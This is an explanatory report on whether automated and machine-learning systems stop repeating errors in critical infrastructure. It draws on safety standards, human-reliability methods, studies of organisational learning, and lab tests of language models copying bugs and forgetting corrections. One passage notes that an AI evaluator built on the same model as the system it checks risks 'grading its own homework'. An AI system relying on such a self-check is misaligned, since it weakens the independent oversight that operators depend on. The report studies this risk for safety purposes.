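# Whether automated systems reduce repeated errors in critical infrastructure, and how to verify them

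## What a repeated error is, and what is claimed for automation

Critical infrastructure is the equipment, facilities and information systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and railways. The people and organisations that run it sometimes repeat their errors. Developers of automated equipment argue that automation, especially machine learning, can prevent this because engineers who correct a fault in one machine can send the correction to every other machine of its type. This raises the questions of whether the claim is true and how anyone could show that it is for a system that has hardly run yet.

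*Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, traces the most commonly cited American definition to a 2001 statute. The definition covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. A European Union directive defines infrastructure as critical if an essential service needs it, and a service as essential if society, the economy, public health and safety or the environment depends on it. Officials who work from the American wording tend to draw up lists of assets, and by 2006 the national list had grown from 160 entries to 77,069, including petting zoos. The European wording is more useful for repeated errors because a small error that recurs in forty pumping stations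 may interrupt more of the water supply than one large failure at a listed dam.

### When an error counts as repeated

A repeated error is an error of a kind that has already occurred, that someone has recognised, and that then happens again. It can happen again at three levels:

- one person or unit, as when an operator who closed the wrong valve in March closes it again in June;
- one fleet or organisation, as when a colleague at another site does it, or a second machine with the same software fails in the same way;
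- one industry, as when a different company does it, although the first company's accident report is public.

To avoid repeating an error, an operator has to remember it, a company has to share the lesson among its sites and keep it when staff leave, and an industry needs firms that will tell their competitors what went wrong.

The number of repeated errors an investigator finds depends on how broadly they define a kind of error, so they need to state the definition before they start counting. If the kind is as narrow as "pump 4 overfilled the tank because its level sensor froze", they will find almost no repeats, but broadening it to "equipment acted on bad data" makes almost every error a repeat.

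### Random and systematic failures

Engineers classify equipment failures by whether wear or design caused them. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the usual definitions from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. A random hardware failure results from degradation and occurs at a random time. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. Repair without such a change will usually leave the cause in place, and engineers can trigger the failure by simulating that cause.

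According to a note in IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, engineers can therefore eliminate a systematic failure once they detect it, but not a random one. *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* quotes the note with approval, but objects that the standard elsewhere applies the term to failures that are not deterministic. For failures that fit the narrow definition, the ability to eliminate them once detected is almost the whole case for automation.

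Systematic failures are also common. An overview of IEC 61508 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so about two thirds of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, and incidents that attract an investigation may not be typical. Still, the finding fits the IEC's account that designers in the 1970s focused mainly on random hardware failures and had to turn to systematic ones as systems grew complex.

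Identical software changes how failures are distributed across a fleet. If each of a hundred controllers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, whatever the cause. If the failures are random and independent, the chance that ten or more controllers fail on the same day is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. If they all come from one fault in shared software, and a condition such as a date or a grid disturbance triggers it everywhere at once, all hundred fail together on one day in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes several units or protective layers fail together. If the trigger is local, the units fail on different days but for the same reason, which is a repeated error.

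*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives the same point for a fleet of software agents that write and deploy code using one shared model. A bad model update affects every agent at once, so adding agents does not dilute the harm. This is a theorem about an idealised fleet, not an observation of a real one, though it is hard to see how it could fail for truly identical software.

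### Fixed rules, frozen models and learning in service

Fixed-rule automation follows logic and settings that engineers wrote, and changes only when they change it. One example is a relay that opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value. In a learning system, engineers fit the behaviour to data. Most learning systems are frozen in service, meaning that the version engineers trained, tested and installed stays the same until they replace it. A few keep learning in service, such as a Nest thermostat, which adapts to its owner's habits.

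Publicity tends to blur the difference between frozen systems and those that learn in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its driving system in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) as "constantly learning", yet it reviews safety-relevant software updates before releasing them. Tesla described its Autopilot in similar words in 2015. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) explains that the company collected data from customers' cars, trained its algorithms on that data, tested the result and released it in a later software update. At both companies, the learning happens in the development process.

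A unit that learns in service can lose a correction, which a frozen version cannot do while it runs. After some months, the learning unit may also no longer match its neighbours, so the record of one unit stops being evidence about another. Freezing has a drawback too, because the plant changes while the model does not. American and Australian security agencies list process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in the equipment that runs essential services (*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*).

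### The claim, and the five links it depends on

Elon Musk stated the claim briefly at the launch of Autopilot: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more careful version. An automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in the company's records. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events, retrains the system on it, and tests the result in simulation. It deploys the new version only after a safety review. Some projects are less ambitious. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a prototype assistant meant to recommend next steps on maintenance requests based on "prior similar events", leaving a person to act on the recommendations.

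In its strongest form, then, the claim is that a correction made once reaches every unit and no unit forgets it. There is a sound reason to take this seriously. The property that lets one fault strike a whole fleet, identical software, also lets one correction mend the whole fleet. No training course does that for people. But the claim holds only if each of five links holds:

1. Somebody, or some device, detects the error.
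2. Engineers find its cause.
3. The correction covers variants of the case as well as the case itself.
4. The correction breaks nothing that worked before.
5. The correction reaches every unit that has the fault.

If each of the five links in the chain held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

In a hypothetical case, a water company runs forty pumping stations with identical controllers. Each controller uses readings from a level sensor to start the pump when the tank is low and stop it when the tank is full. At one station, the sensor's radio link drops out during filling. The software keeps using the last reading, 62% full, so the pump keeps running.

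A float switch at the top of the tank cuts the power. No water spills, so nobody asks why the switch acted, and the event sits in a log among hundreds of others. The backup has worked, but it has also hidden the error (link 1). *The paradox on robocar accidents* observes that neural networks' perception errors tend to be intermittent. The network misses an object in one frame of video and picks it up in a later one, which leaves little for anyone to notice. Waymo built its Critic to search for such errors. However, Waymo derives the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from one underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the driving and the check on the driving. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company warns that without a robust Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". It also uses feedback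 from riders and communities, who do not share the model's blind spots.

Even if an engineer reads the log, the company may treat a systematic failure as a random one (link 2). A technician replaces the sensor's radio, the station runs normally and the company closes the job. The radio failed by chance, but the software never checks how old a reading is, and that fault is still present in all forty stations. In its 2025 account of its loop, Waymo goes straight from the flagged event to the improved behaviour and names no separate diagnosis step. This may work well enough where the improved behaviour generalises, but it gives engineers less information for finding other events with the same cause.

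The water company's engineers eventually find the missing check and add a rule that rejects any reading unchanged for ten minutes. The rule catches the frozen sensor but misses a sensor that drifts slowly and a faulty receiver that alternates between two old values, although both also leave the pump running on a false level (link 3). If the system used a neural network, the engineers would have to add examples and retrain it instead of writing a rule. *The paradox on robocar accidents* advises making the retraining extensive enough "to avoid related errors", but the engineers can learn how much is enough only by testing.

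The new rule also has a side effect. On a quiet night, with the pump off and nobody drawing water, the true level can stay the same for an hour. The software then rejects the correct reading and locks the pump out until a technician comes, and the morning demand empties the tank (link 4). Such corrections are a known source of failures. In the British study, changes made after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the failures, though not all of those changes were corrections. In fixed-rule software, an engineer can trace which functions a change touches, but retraining a network can change its behaviour in cases unrelated to the correction. Researchers use the term negative flip for a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

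The next step is distribution (link 5). Thirty-one stations receive the update over the network. Six have no connection and must wait for a visit, and three have older hardware that cannot run it. Two years later, a technician installs a spare controller from the storeroom and brings the old version back. The water company in the next valley buys from the same supplier but has heard nothing about the error or the update. Musk's "all" likewise meant only one company's cars. According to *The paradox on robocar accidents*, developers who have spent heavily on test driving are highly reluctant to publish what they learned from it. A correction that reaches every car in one fleet may therefore still leave other companies to repeat the error.

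### Measuring how often equipment fails

Engineers measure the reliability of equipment that works continuously, such as the pump controller, by its failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation. For equipment that does nothing for months and then has to act, such as the float switch, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a protective function fails when a demand on it arises. Multiplying the frequency of demands by the pfd gives the frequency of the accident. In an IEC example, a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years does so about every 800 years once a safety function with a pfd of 1/80 is added.

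Both measures depend on the operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations that a system meets in service. The forty controllers rarely fail in a town with good radio reception. If the company installs the same software in a mountain valley where the link drops every night, the failure rate jumps, although the code is the same. According to a note in IEC 61508, engineers cannot accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. A statistician can reply that these events still occur with some frequency in a given profile, so a rate exists even though the fault itself is deterministic. Both points are valid, so a figure for software is of little use without the profile that produced it.

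IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The demand column applies to functions that face a demand no more than once a year.

| SIL | Demand operation: average pfd | Continuous or high-demand operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
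| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve or breaker, not to a piece of software. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures, but for systematic failures the standard prescribes development practices that become stricter at higher levels. A SIL therefore depends partly on calculation and partly on confidence in the development process. Designers can multiply the pfds of two protective layers only if the layers are independent. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, accepts layers as independent only where an engineer can demonstrate that they have no potential for common-cause failure. Where some potential remains, engineers estimate the common-cause part with a beta factor.

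The current edition of the standard dates from 2010. In June 2026, the IEC registered the final draft of a new part on software. The third edition of the general part adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to its scope.

All these measures require an operating record, which a new system lacks. Its makers cannot show that it has stopped repeating errors, because it has not yet had the chance to make any. They also cannot wait to measure its failure rate, since SIL 4 allows at most about one dangerous failure in 11,400 years of continuous operation. After more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo maintains that nothing substitutes for fully autonomous operation. If so, the best evidence becomes available only after someone has decided to let the system run. Each correction raises the same problem, because the corrected version is also a new system with no record of its own.

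## Records of people and organisations repeating errors

Automation has to improve on the long record of the people whose work it would take over, though a new system has no operating record of its own. Nuclear plant analysts estimate how likely a person is to make a given error, and how much more likely a second error becomes after a first. Management researchers count accidents at airlines and rocket operators to see whether organisations have fewer accidents after earlier ones.

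### Error probabilities for one person

Human reliability analysis is the part of risk assessment that estimates how often people fail at their tasks. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann set it out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst divides a job into tasks, draws them as a tree that branches into success and failure, and assigns each task a human error probability. The analyst then combines the branches to calculate the probability that the whole job fails. If a technician has a 0.01 probability of getting each of five steps wrong and no chance to recover, the job fails about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵).

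This sum assumes that the steps are independent, but they often are not. A technician who misreads the procedure at one valve may well misread it at the next. In THERP, the analyst judges how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance of a second error after a first, where N is the probability of the second error on its own.

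| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | N = 0.01 | N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of N and certainty. Low dependence gives certainty a weight of 1/20, so the chance of a second error after a first cannot fall below 5%, however skilled the person is. If training cuts N from 0.01 to 0.001, first errors become ten times rarer, but the chance of a second after a first hardly changes. To lower that chance, a manager has to weaken the link between the tasks, for example by giving the second valve to a different technician on a different day. At N = 0.01, a technician gets both valves wrong once in 10,000 jobs if the errors are independent, and about once in 200 if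 dependence is high. The formulas play roughly the same role for human error as the beta factor does for equipment failures with a common cause.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park began measuring the weights by having students raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of actions, they counted how often a student who failed at the first also failed at the second. Their estimated weights ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's middle levels.

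These figures are too uncertain to replace the old ones. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two double failures. All eight pairs had at least one double failure. If the researchers left out pairs that had none, the estimates are too high. The researchers used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, so the results may not apply to a control room.

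*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for estimating the probability of human error. The analyst identifies how an operator's thinking could fail, such as by missing a signal, and which conditions affect performance, such as time pressure. According to the NRC, these two inputs determine the error probability, which software helps to calculate. The NRC explains in a separate report that the data behind the wider IDHEAS family come from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the agency has begun to use IDHEAS-ECA and is considering it as a replacement for SPAR-H, an older method.

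IDHEAS-ECA is based on broader evidence than THERP's dependence weights, but both methods deal with people doing a particular job. A plant manager who wants to know whether staff will repeat an error next year, after an inquiry and retraining, needs accident records.

### Whether organisations learn from their accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, including pilot error and maintenance error, and tested whether an airline that had made more errors in one category later made fewer in that category. This is the closest thing to a direct test of repeated errors by organisations.

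Across all events, each earlier error was associated with a 0.7% increase in later errors, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For events with a single cause, each earlier error of a type was associated with about 16% fewer later errors of that type. Experience of accidents with two or three causes did not reduce accidents with the same combination. Airlines apparently corrected simple faults but had much more trouble with compound ones.

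The finding may overstate how often airlines repeated errors. With only 23 categories, two pilot errors in the same category can be quite different mistakes. Some airlines may also have had lasting problems, such as difficult routes, that kept producing one type of error even while their staff were learning. The statistical model adjusts for such differences between airlines but may not do so fully.

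Research on space launches is more encouraging. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to a review in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors affect the probability of an either-or outcome. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than organisations with none on record. After a year, they also retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If the loss continued at the same rate, an organisation would retain about 56% of a failure's lesson after five years and 31% after ten. However, the study counted launch failures of any kind, so a lower failure rate need not mean that engineers had stopped repeating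 particular errors.

The method used to measure learning from failure is also open to doubt. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could occur. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts failure from the numbers of earlier successes and failures, and the results showed statistically significant learning from failure.

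This happens because the count of failures stays constant between one failure and the next while the count of successes rises, and each stretch ends in a failure. Within each stretch, a higher count of successes therefore goes with a higher chance of failure. Over the whole series, however, the chance of failure does not change. The regression can fit both patterns only by estimating that earlier failures reduce the chance of failure, which a researcher will read as learning. A second problem makes the significance test far too lenient. Results that should appear by chance in 5% of the simulated datasets appeared in roughly half of them.

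Bennett and Snyder list the launch study and the airline study among those with similar designs, but they did not reanalyse either. Their criticism applies most directly to Madsen and Desai, who used cumulative counts of successes and failures. It is less of a problem for the finding that airlines did not reduce errors of the same type, because a flaw that makes organisations appear to learn cannot easily explain a finding that they did not. When Bennett and Snyder applied a corrected method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation was associated with a higher chance of failure in later ones. The statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure is therefore weaker than the published effect sizes suggest.

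### Columbia, Concorde and Falcon 1

Individual cases show more clearly where organisations fail to learn from an error. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its solid rocket boosters. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In early 2003, insulation broke off Columbia in the same way, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. This time, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes to NASA's operations, communications and management, according to strategy+business.

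Desai attributes the difference in response to the outcomes, since NASA counted the Atlantis flight as a success. The hazard was the same on both flights. After Atlantis, NASA was in a similar position to the water company whose float switch had stopped the tank from overflowing, except that NASA's managers had detected the error and still did not treat it as something to correct.

Companies also fail to learn from each other. Haunschild and Sullivan cite the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The two airlines flew the same rare aircraft in a heavily regulated industry, yet they responded differently to the same safety advice for five years. This does not establish that the deflector caused the crash.

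A newcomer to an industry may not know that advice on avoiding an error exists. SpaceX had three launch failures with its Falcon 1 rocket before its first success, and some of the causes resembled those behind failures of rockets that had first flown decades earlier. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* suggests that the company could have learned this sooner and at less cost. The earlier failures belonged to other organisations, so the errors were repeats only for the industry as a whole.

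### Why organisations forget

One cause is that a project team may leave without writing down what went wrong, taking that knowledge with them. Desai told the University of Colorado Denver that managers may also respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the entire workforce, and so dismiss the people who know most about it.

Blame also discourages people from reporting errors. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations was truly blameworthy. They usually gave single-digit answers, perhaps 2% to 5%. When she asked what share was treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. These are off-the-cuff estimates, but a gap that large gives employees a good reason not to report errors.

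Even when a report exists, managers may not act on it. Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003) attributes many disasters to organisations that ignored the warning signs of earlier incidents or failed to learn from the past. Haunschild and Sullivan collect examples from other authors, including ignored warnings before the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Repeated problems with Boeing 737-200s pitching nose-up also received little attention.

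The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run the Incident Reporting System to help nuclear plants avoid repeating significant events. The Nuclear Energy Agency nevertheless found enough recurrences to devote a technical opinion paper, *Recurring Events*, to them. Circulating a report evidently does not ensure that every plant changes its practice.

Investigators can also define the cause too narrowly. If an airline decides that a pilot caused an accident and replaces the pilot, it may consider the problem solved, although the conditions that led to the mistake remain. An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example. A pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the drive covers after inspecting the engines, and both engines lost their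 oil in flight. The accidents appeared unrelated until the airline looked further and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had rushed because it emphasised punctual departures. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might only have made its de-icing rule stricter.

Haunschild and Sullivan's statistics are consistent with this account. They measured the variety of causes in an airline's past accidents and incidents with an index that is zero when every cause falls in one category and rises as the causes spread evenly over more categories. Airlines one standard deviation higher on the index later had 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, a reduction of about 40% from the average of 4.07. Bennett and Snyder's caution about the method also applies here, and the study does not show whether the airlines investigated more deeply or the pilots learned more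 from varied accidents.

Nuclear event reports suggest that investigators who look only at operators' mistakes could miss other errors that contributed. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, classified 190 reports from Chinese plants between 2007 and 2020. Active errors, which are the immediate mistakes of people at the controls or on the job, played a part in 53% of the events. Latent errors, which occur in areas such as supervision, planning or organisation and may go unnoticed for years, played a part in 92%. At least 45% of the events must therefore have involved both, so a plant that corrects only the active error will usually leave a latent one uncorrected. These percentages do not measure how often plants repeated errors.

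Software can remedy only part of this. It can preserve a correction after the people who know it retire or move to another company, but nobody writes one for an error that managers dismiss or simply blame on the pilot.

### Commercial aviation as a counterexample

Airlines have nonetheless become much safer. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for eleven American carriers in 1957–60 and 1981–86, and all eleven improved. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8, and Alaska Airlines' fell from 95.5 to 3.3. By the 1990s, a fatal accident occurred about once in three million flights. These figures are evidence against any claim that human organisations cannot learn.

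Only part of the improvement came from learning. Technology advanced and regulators tightened their supervision over the same decades, and a more reliable engine could reduce an airline's accidents even if the airline had learned nothing from earlier ones. Accident rates alone are not enough to separate these influences.

There is some evidence that airlines benefited from one another's experience. Those with mixed fleets had fewer accidents as the whole industry accumulated miles, even though the variety of their own past accidents made no measurable difference. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines may have better access to industry information and more staff to analyse it, or may face more pressure from regulators. They also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who suggested that the industry's efficient sharing of information on errors might help explain why it has few serious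 accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents at every airline and publishes its findings, so airlines do not have to rely on competitors to disclose what went wrong.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) observes that as the aviation industry reduces accidents and serious incidents, it will have less to learn from if it studies only those. It recommends learning from all operations, including flights where nothing goes wrong. For NASA, that would have meant investigating the foam on Atlantis as thoroughly as it later investigated the foam on Columbia.

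## Laboratory tests of whether learning systems repeat errors

In a laboratory, researchers can isolate a cause of repeated errors by giving a learning system the same task twice and changing only one condition. Accident records seldom let them separate causes this way. Most of these experiments use computer code, images or games instead of plant equipment, but they show how a learning system can repeat an error and what engineers can do about it.

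### Copying errors from people

Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text or code that a person wrote. Training rewards the model for matching the human version even when it is wrong, so a common mistake counts as a good prediction.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested whether language models repeat programmers' mistakes, using 16,899 bugs from Java programs. Each bug was a single faulty statement that someone had later fixed. The researchers gave each model the code that came before the statement and checked whether its continuation matched the bug or the fix. Davinci, the larger of the two OpenAI Codex models tested, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. In the other 10,180 cases it wrote something else. The researchers checked 401 of those by hand and found that about 90% were also wrong.

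Davinci repeated 26% of the programmers' mistakes word for word and avoided 13%, a ratio of two to one. The set contains only cases in which a programmer made a mistake, so the original programmers would score 16,899 bugs and no fixes. The experiment therefore does not measure how often Davinci makes mistakes in ordinary code.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of seven models on 546 lines from another collection of Java bugs. The completions matched or resembled the fix 1,054 times and the bug 1,043 times. Of the completions that matched or resembled the bug, 415 (40%) were identical to it. The abstract gives 44%, which the counts do not support. For GPT-4o the share was 83%, although it also reproduced more fixes exactly than any other model. The researchers compared the text of the lines without running the code, so some of the near-matches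 to the bug may be harmless.

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models produce these bugs only because they memorised them, in which case engineers could solve the problem by removing faulty code from the training data. The study looked up Jesse's 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes in a public collection of code used to train the tested models. In 67% of the pairs, neither the bug nor the fix appeared there. The models still produced the bug more often than the fix in those cases, perhaps because the bugs resemble common programming slips. They produced the bug most often when only the bug had been in the training data. Having only the fix there helped very little, which suggests that adding correct code to a model's training data may do little to correct it. However, the tested models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters.

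Much stronger models copy errors from the code they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools to read files, edit them and run programs. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once left a security flaw, then asked each agent to fill the gap. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood a known attack in 91% of runs when the similar code contained the check and 42% when it did not. Across five models, the success rate fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points.

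The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the existing code. In 96 tasks that involved writing a separate web application, flawed applications in neighbouring folders lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, while sound ones raised it by 4.4 points. The researchers had chosen the 20 C and C++ tasks because similar code existed nearby, so the larger effect in those tasks applies only where there is relevant code to copy. A utility's old control software could easily contain such code, and an agent asked to extend it would have the utility's own uncorrected errors as examples.

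However, models trained on human output do not always reproduce human errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at a rating of around 1,500 when they set it to choose the most likely move almost every time. They explain this as a majority vote, in which weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is often still the most common one.

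Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the rest spread evenly over ten poor ones. Each poor move then has a 6% share, so a model that always plays the most common move plays the best one. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the model makes it every time. The result therefore depends on how varied the players' mistakes are. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to outplay them, which the researchers attribute to less varied play. A model trained on plant logs might similarly avoid the slips of individual operators but always repeat a shortcut that most of the shift takes.

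### Forgetting old cases

Other errors appear only when engineers retrain a model. Training on new cases can worsen its performance on old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights. In each training step, a program measures the error on a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. As *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out, this calculation uses only the current batch or a few recent ones, so it doesn't account for what the network learned earlier.

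A model with two weights can show the effect. Suppose the water company uses one to decide whether to reject a level reading. Its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are whether the reading has stayed unchanged and whether the pump is running. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and an output of 1 means "reject". Both weights start at 0, so the model accepts every reading. That is right for an unchanged reading on a quiet night with the pump off, but wrong for an unchanged reading while the pump is running.

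The engineers now train the model on the frozen sensor alone. Both signals are 1 in that case, so each step raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and the output is 1. On a quiet night only the first signal is 1, so the output has risen from 0 to 0.5. The model is now halfway to rejecting a correct reading, although the engineers never trained it on a wrong answer for that case.

For models whose input features stay fixed, *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* gives the added loss on old cases as exactly ½ΔᵀΣΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and Σ records how strongly the old cases activate each feature and each pair of features. In the example, only the first weight matters on a quiet night, so the added loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives the conditions under which forgetting is least and most severe. If old and new cases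 use separate features, training on the new ones does not change the old features. Forgetting is worst when the cases share features that should push the output in opposite directions for old and new cases, as with the unchanged reading in the example.

The usual remedy is replay, in which engineers mix old cases into the new training data. If they train the small model on the quiet night and the frozen sensor together, the weights settle at 0 and 1. The model then rejects an unchanged reading only when the pump is running, so it still handles the old case correctly and has learned to use the pump's status to distinguish the two.

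Replay also works well in larger models. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), an approximate form of replay reduced forgetting in language models about threefold without impairing what they learned from the new data. Adding a small penalty term reduced forgetting more than sevenfold. A penalty ten times larger almost eliminated it, but the models learned the new material slightly less well.

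A plant may not be able to use replay, because replay requires the old training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy for forgetting but notes that the original training data are rarely available for modern models. A utility that buys a trained model from a supplier could easily face this problem. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can forget even when engineers replay every old case.

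Researchers who build models for power grids and machinery already design them to limit forgetting of earlier training. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) describes a model that calculates how power flows through a grid. Because switching and outages change the grid, the developers adapt the model using new scenarios mixed with a random sample of stored old ones, a method called replay. *ProDER* (2025) applies a related method to predicting faults in smart grids. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) combines a restricted form of replay with a separate classifier for each set of operating conditions.

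Random selection is a poor way to preserve rare cases. If engineers keep a random 1% of the old data, a fault that occurs five times in those data has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of being left out entirely. To prevent repeated errors, they should store every corrected error and fill only the remaining space with randomly chosen data.

### Updates that fix some cases and break others

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which models forgot many individual examples while their overall accuracy stayed stable. Engineers can detect this forgetting by comparing a model's old and new versions case by case and counting the negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

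Suppose a company tests an update on 10,000 cases, and the number of errors falls from 500 to 400.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update fixed 300 of the 10,000 test cases and broke 200 that the old version had got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these 200 cases negative flips, and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases, here 2%. Accuracy rose from 95% to 96%, but half of the updated version's 400 errors were new. An operator who had learned where the old version failed would be unprepared for the new ones.

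A negative flip is a repeated error only if an earlier version failed in the same kind of situation, as when an update brings back an error that engineers corrected two versions ago.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that retraining on all the old and new data together, which it describes as the straightforward way to update a model, leads to a high rate of these negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that the flips are most likely when engineers add new categories for the model to distinguish, and that they can affect even cases the old version got right with high confidence.

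Before each release, a company should test the new version against every error the company has ever corrected, and treat any failure as a reason not to release it. This would catch the return of a recorded error, but it would miss a new error in a case that had always worked and that nobody thought to record.

### Corrections that are too narrow

A correction can also pass a test on the recorded case but fail on variants of it, as when the water company's rule caught a frozen sensor but missed a drifting one. Waymo's correction for stopped school buses failed in service. Laboratory evidence on this problem is less direct than the evidence on copying or forgetting.

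Sun and colleagues had to guard against repairs that stop only one form of an attack when they prepared their web applications. Some of these applications let users request files by name, and an attacker can add characters to the name that lead out of the permitted folder. A filter that removes those characters stops the recorded attack, but the attacker can encode them differently or use backslashes. The researchers therefore tested every relevant application against a shared set of such variants. They also inspected each repair by hand to make sure it removed the flaw rather than just blocking the test inputs.

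Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes, such as the wording of a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same tasks in their original wording and in five paraphrases. Many models did worse on the paraphrases, although the newest ones had generally improved somewhat. An agent that has passed a test on one instruction may therefore still fail when a different shift supervisor words the same request differently. Most of the 15 models coped well when the researchers made their software tools fail at random.

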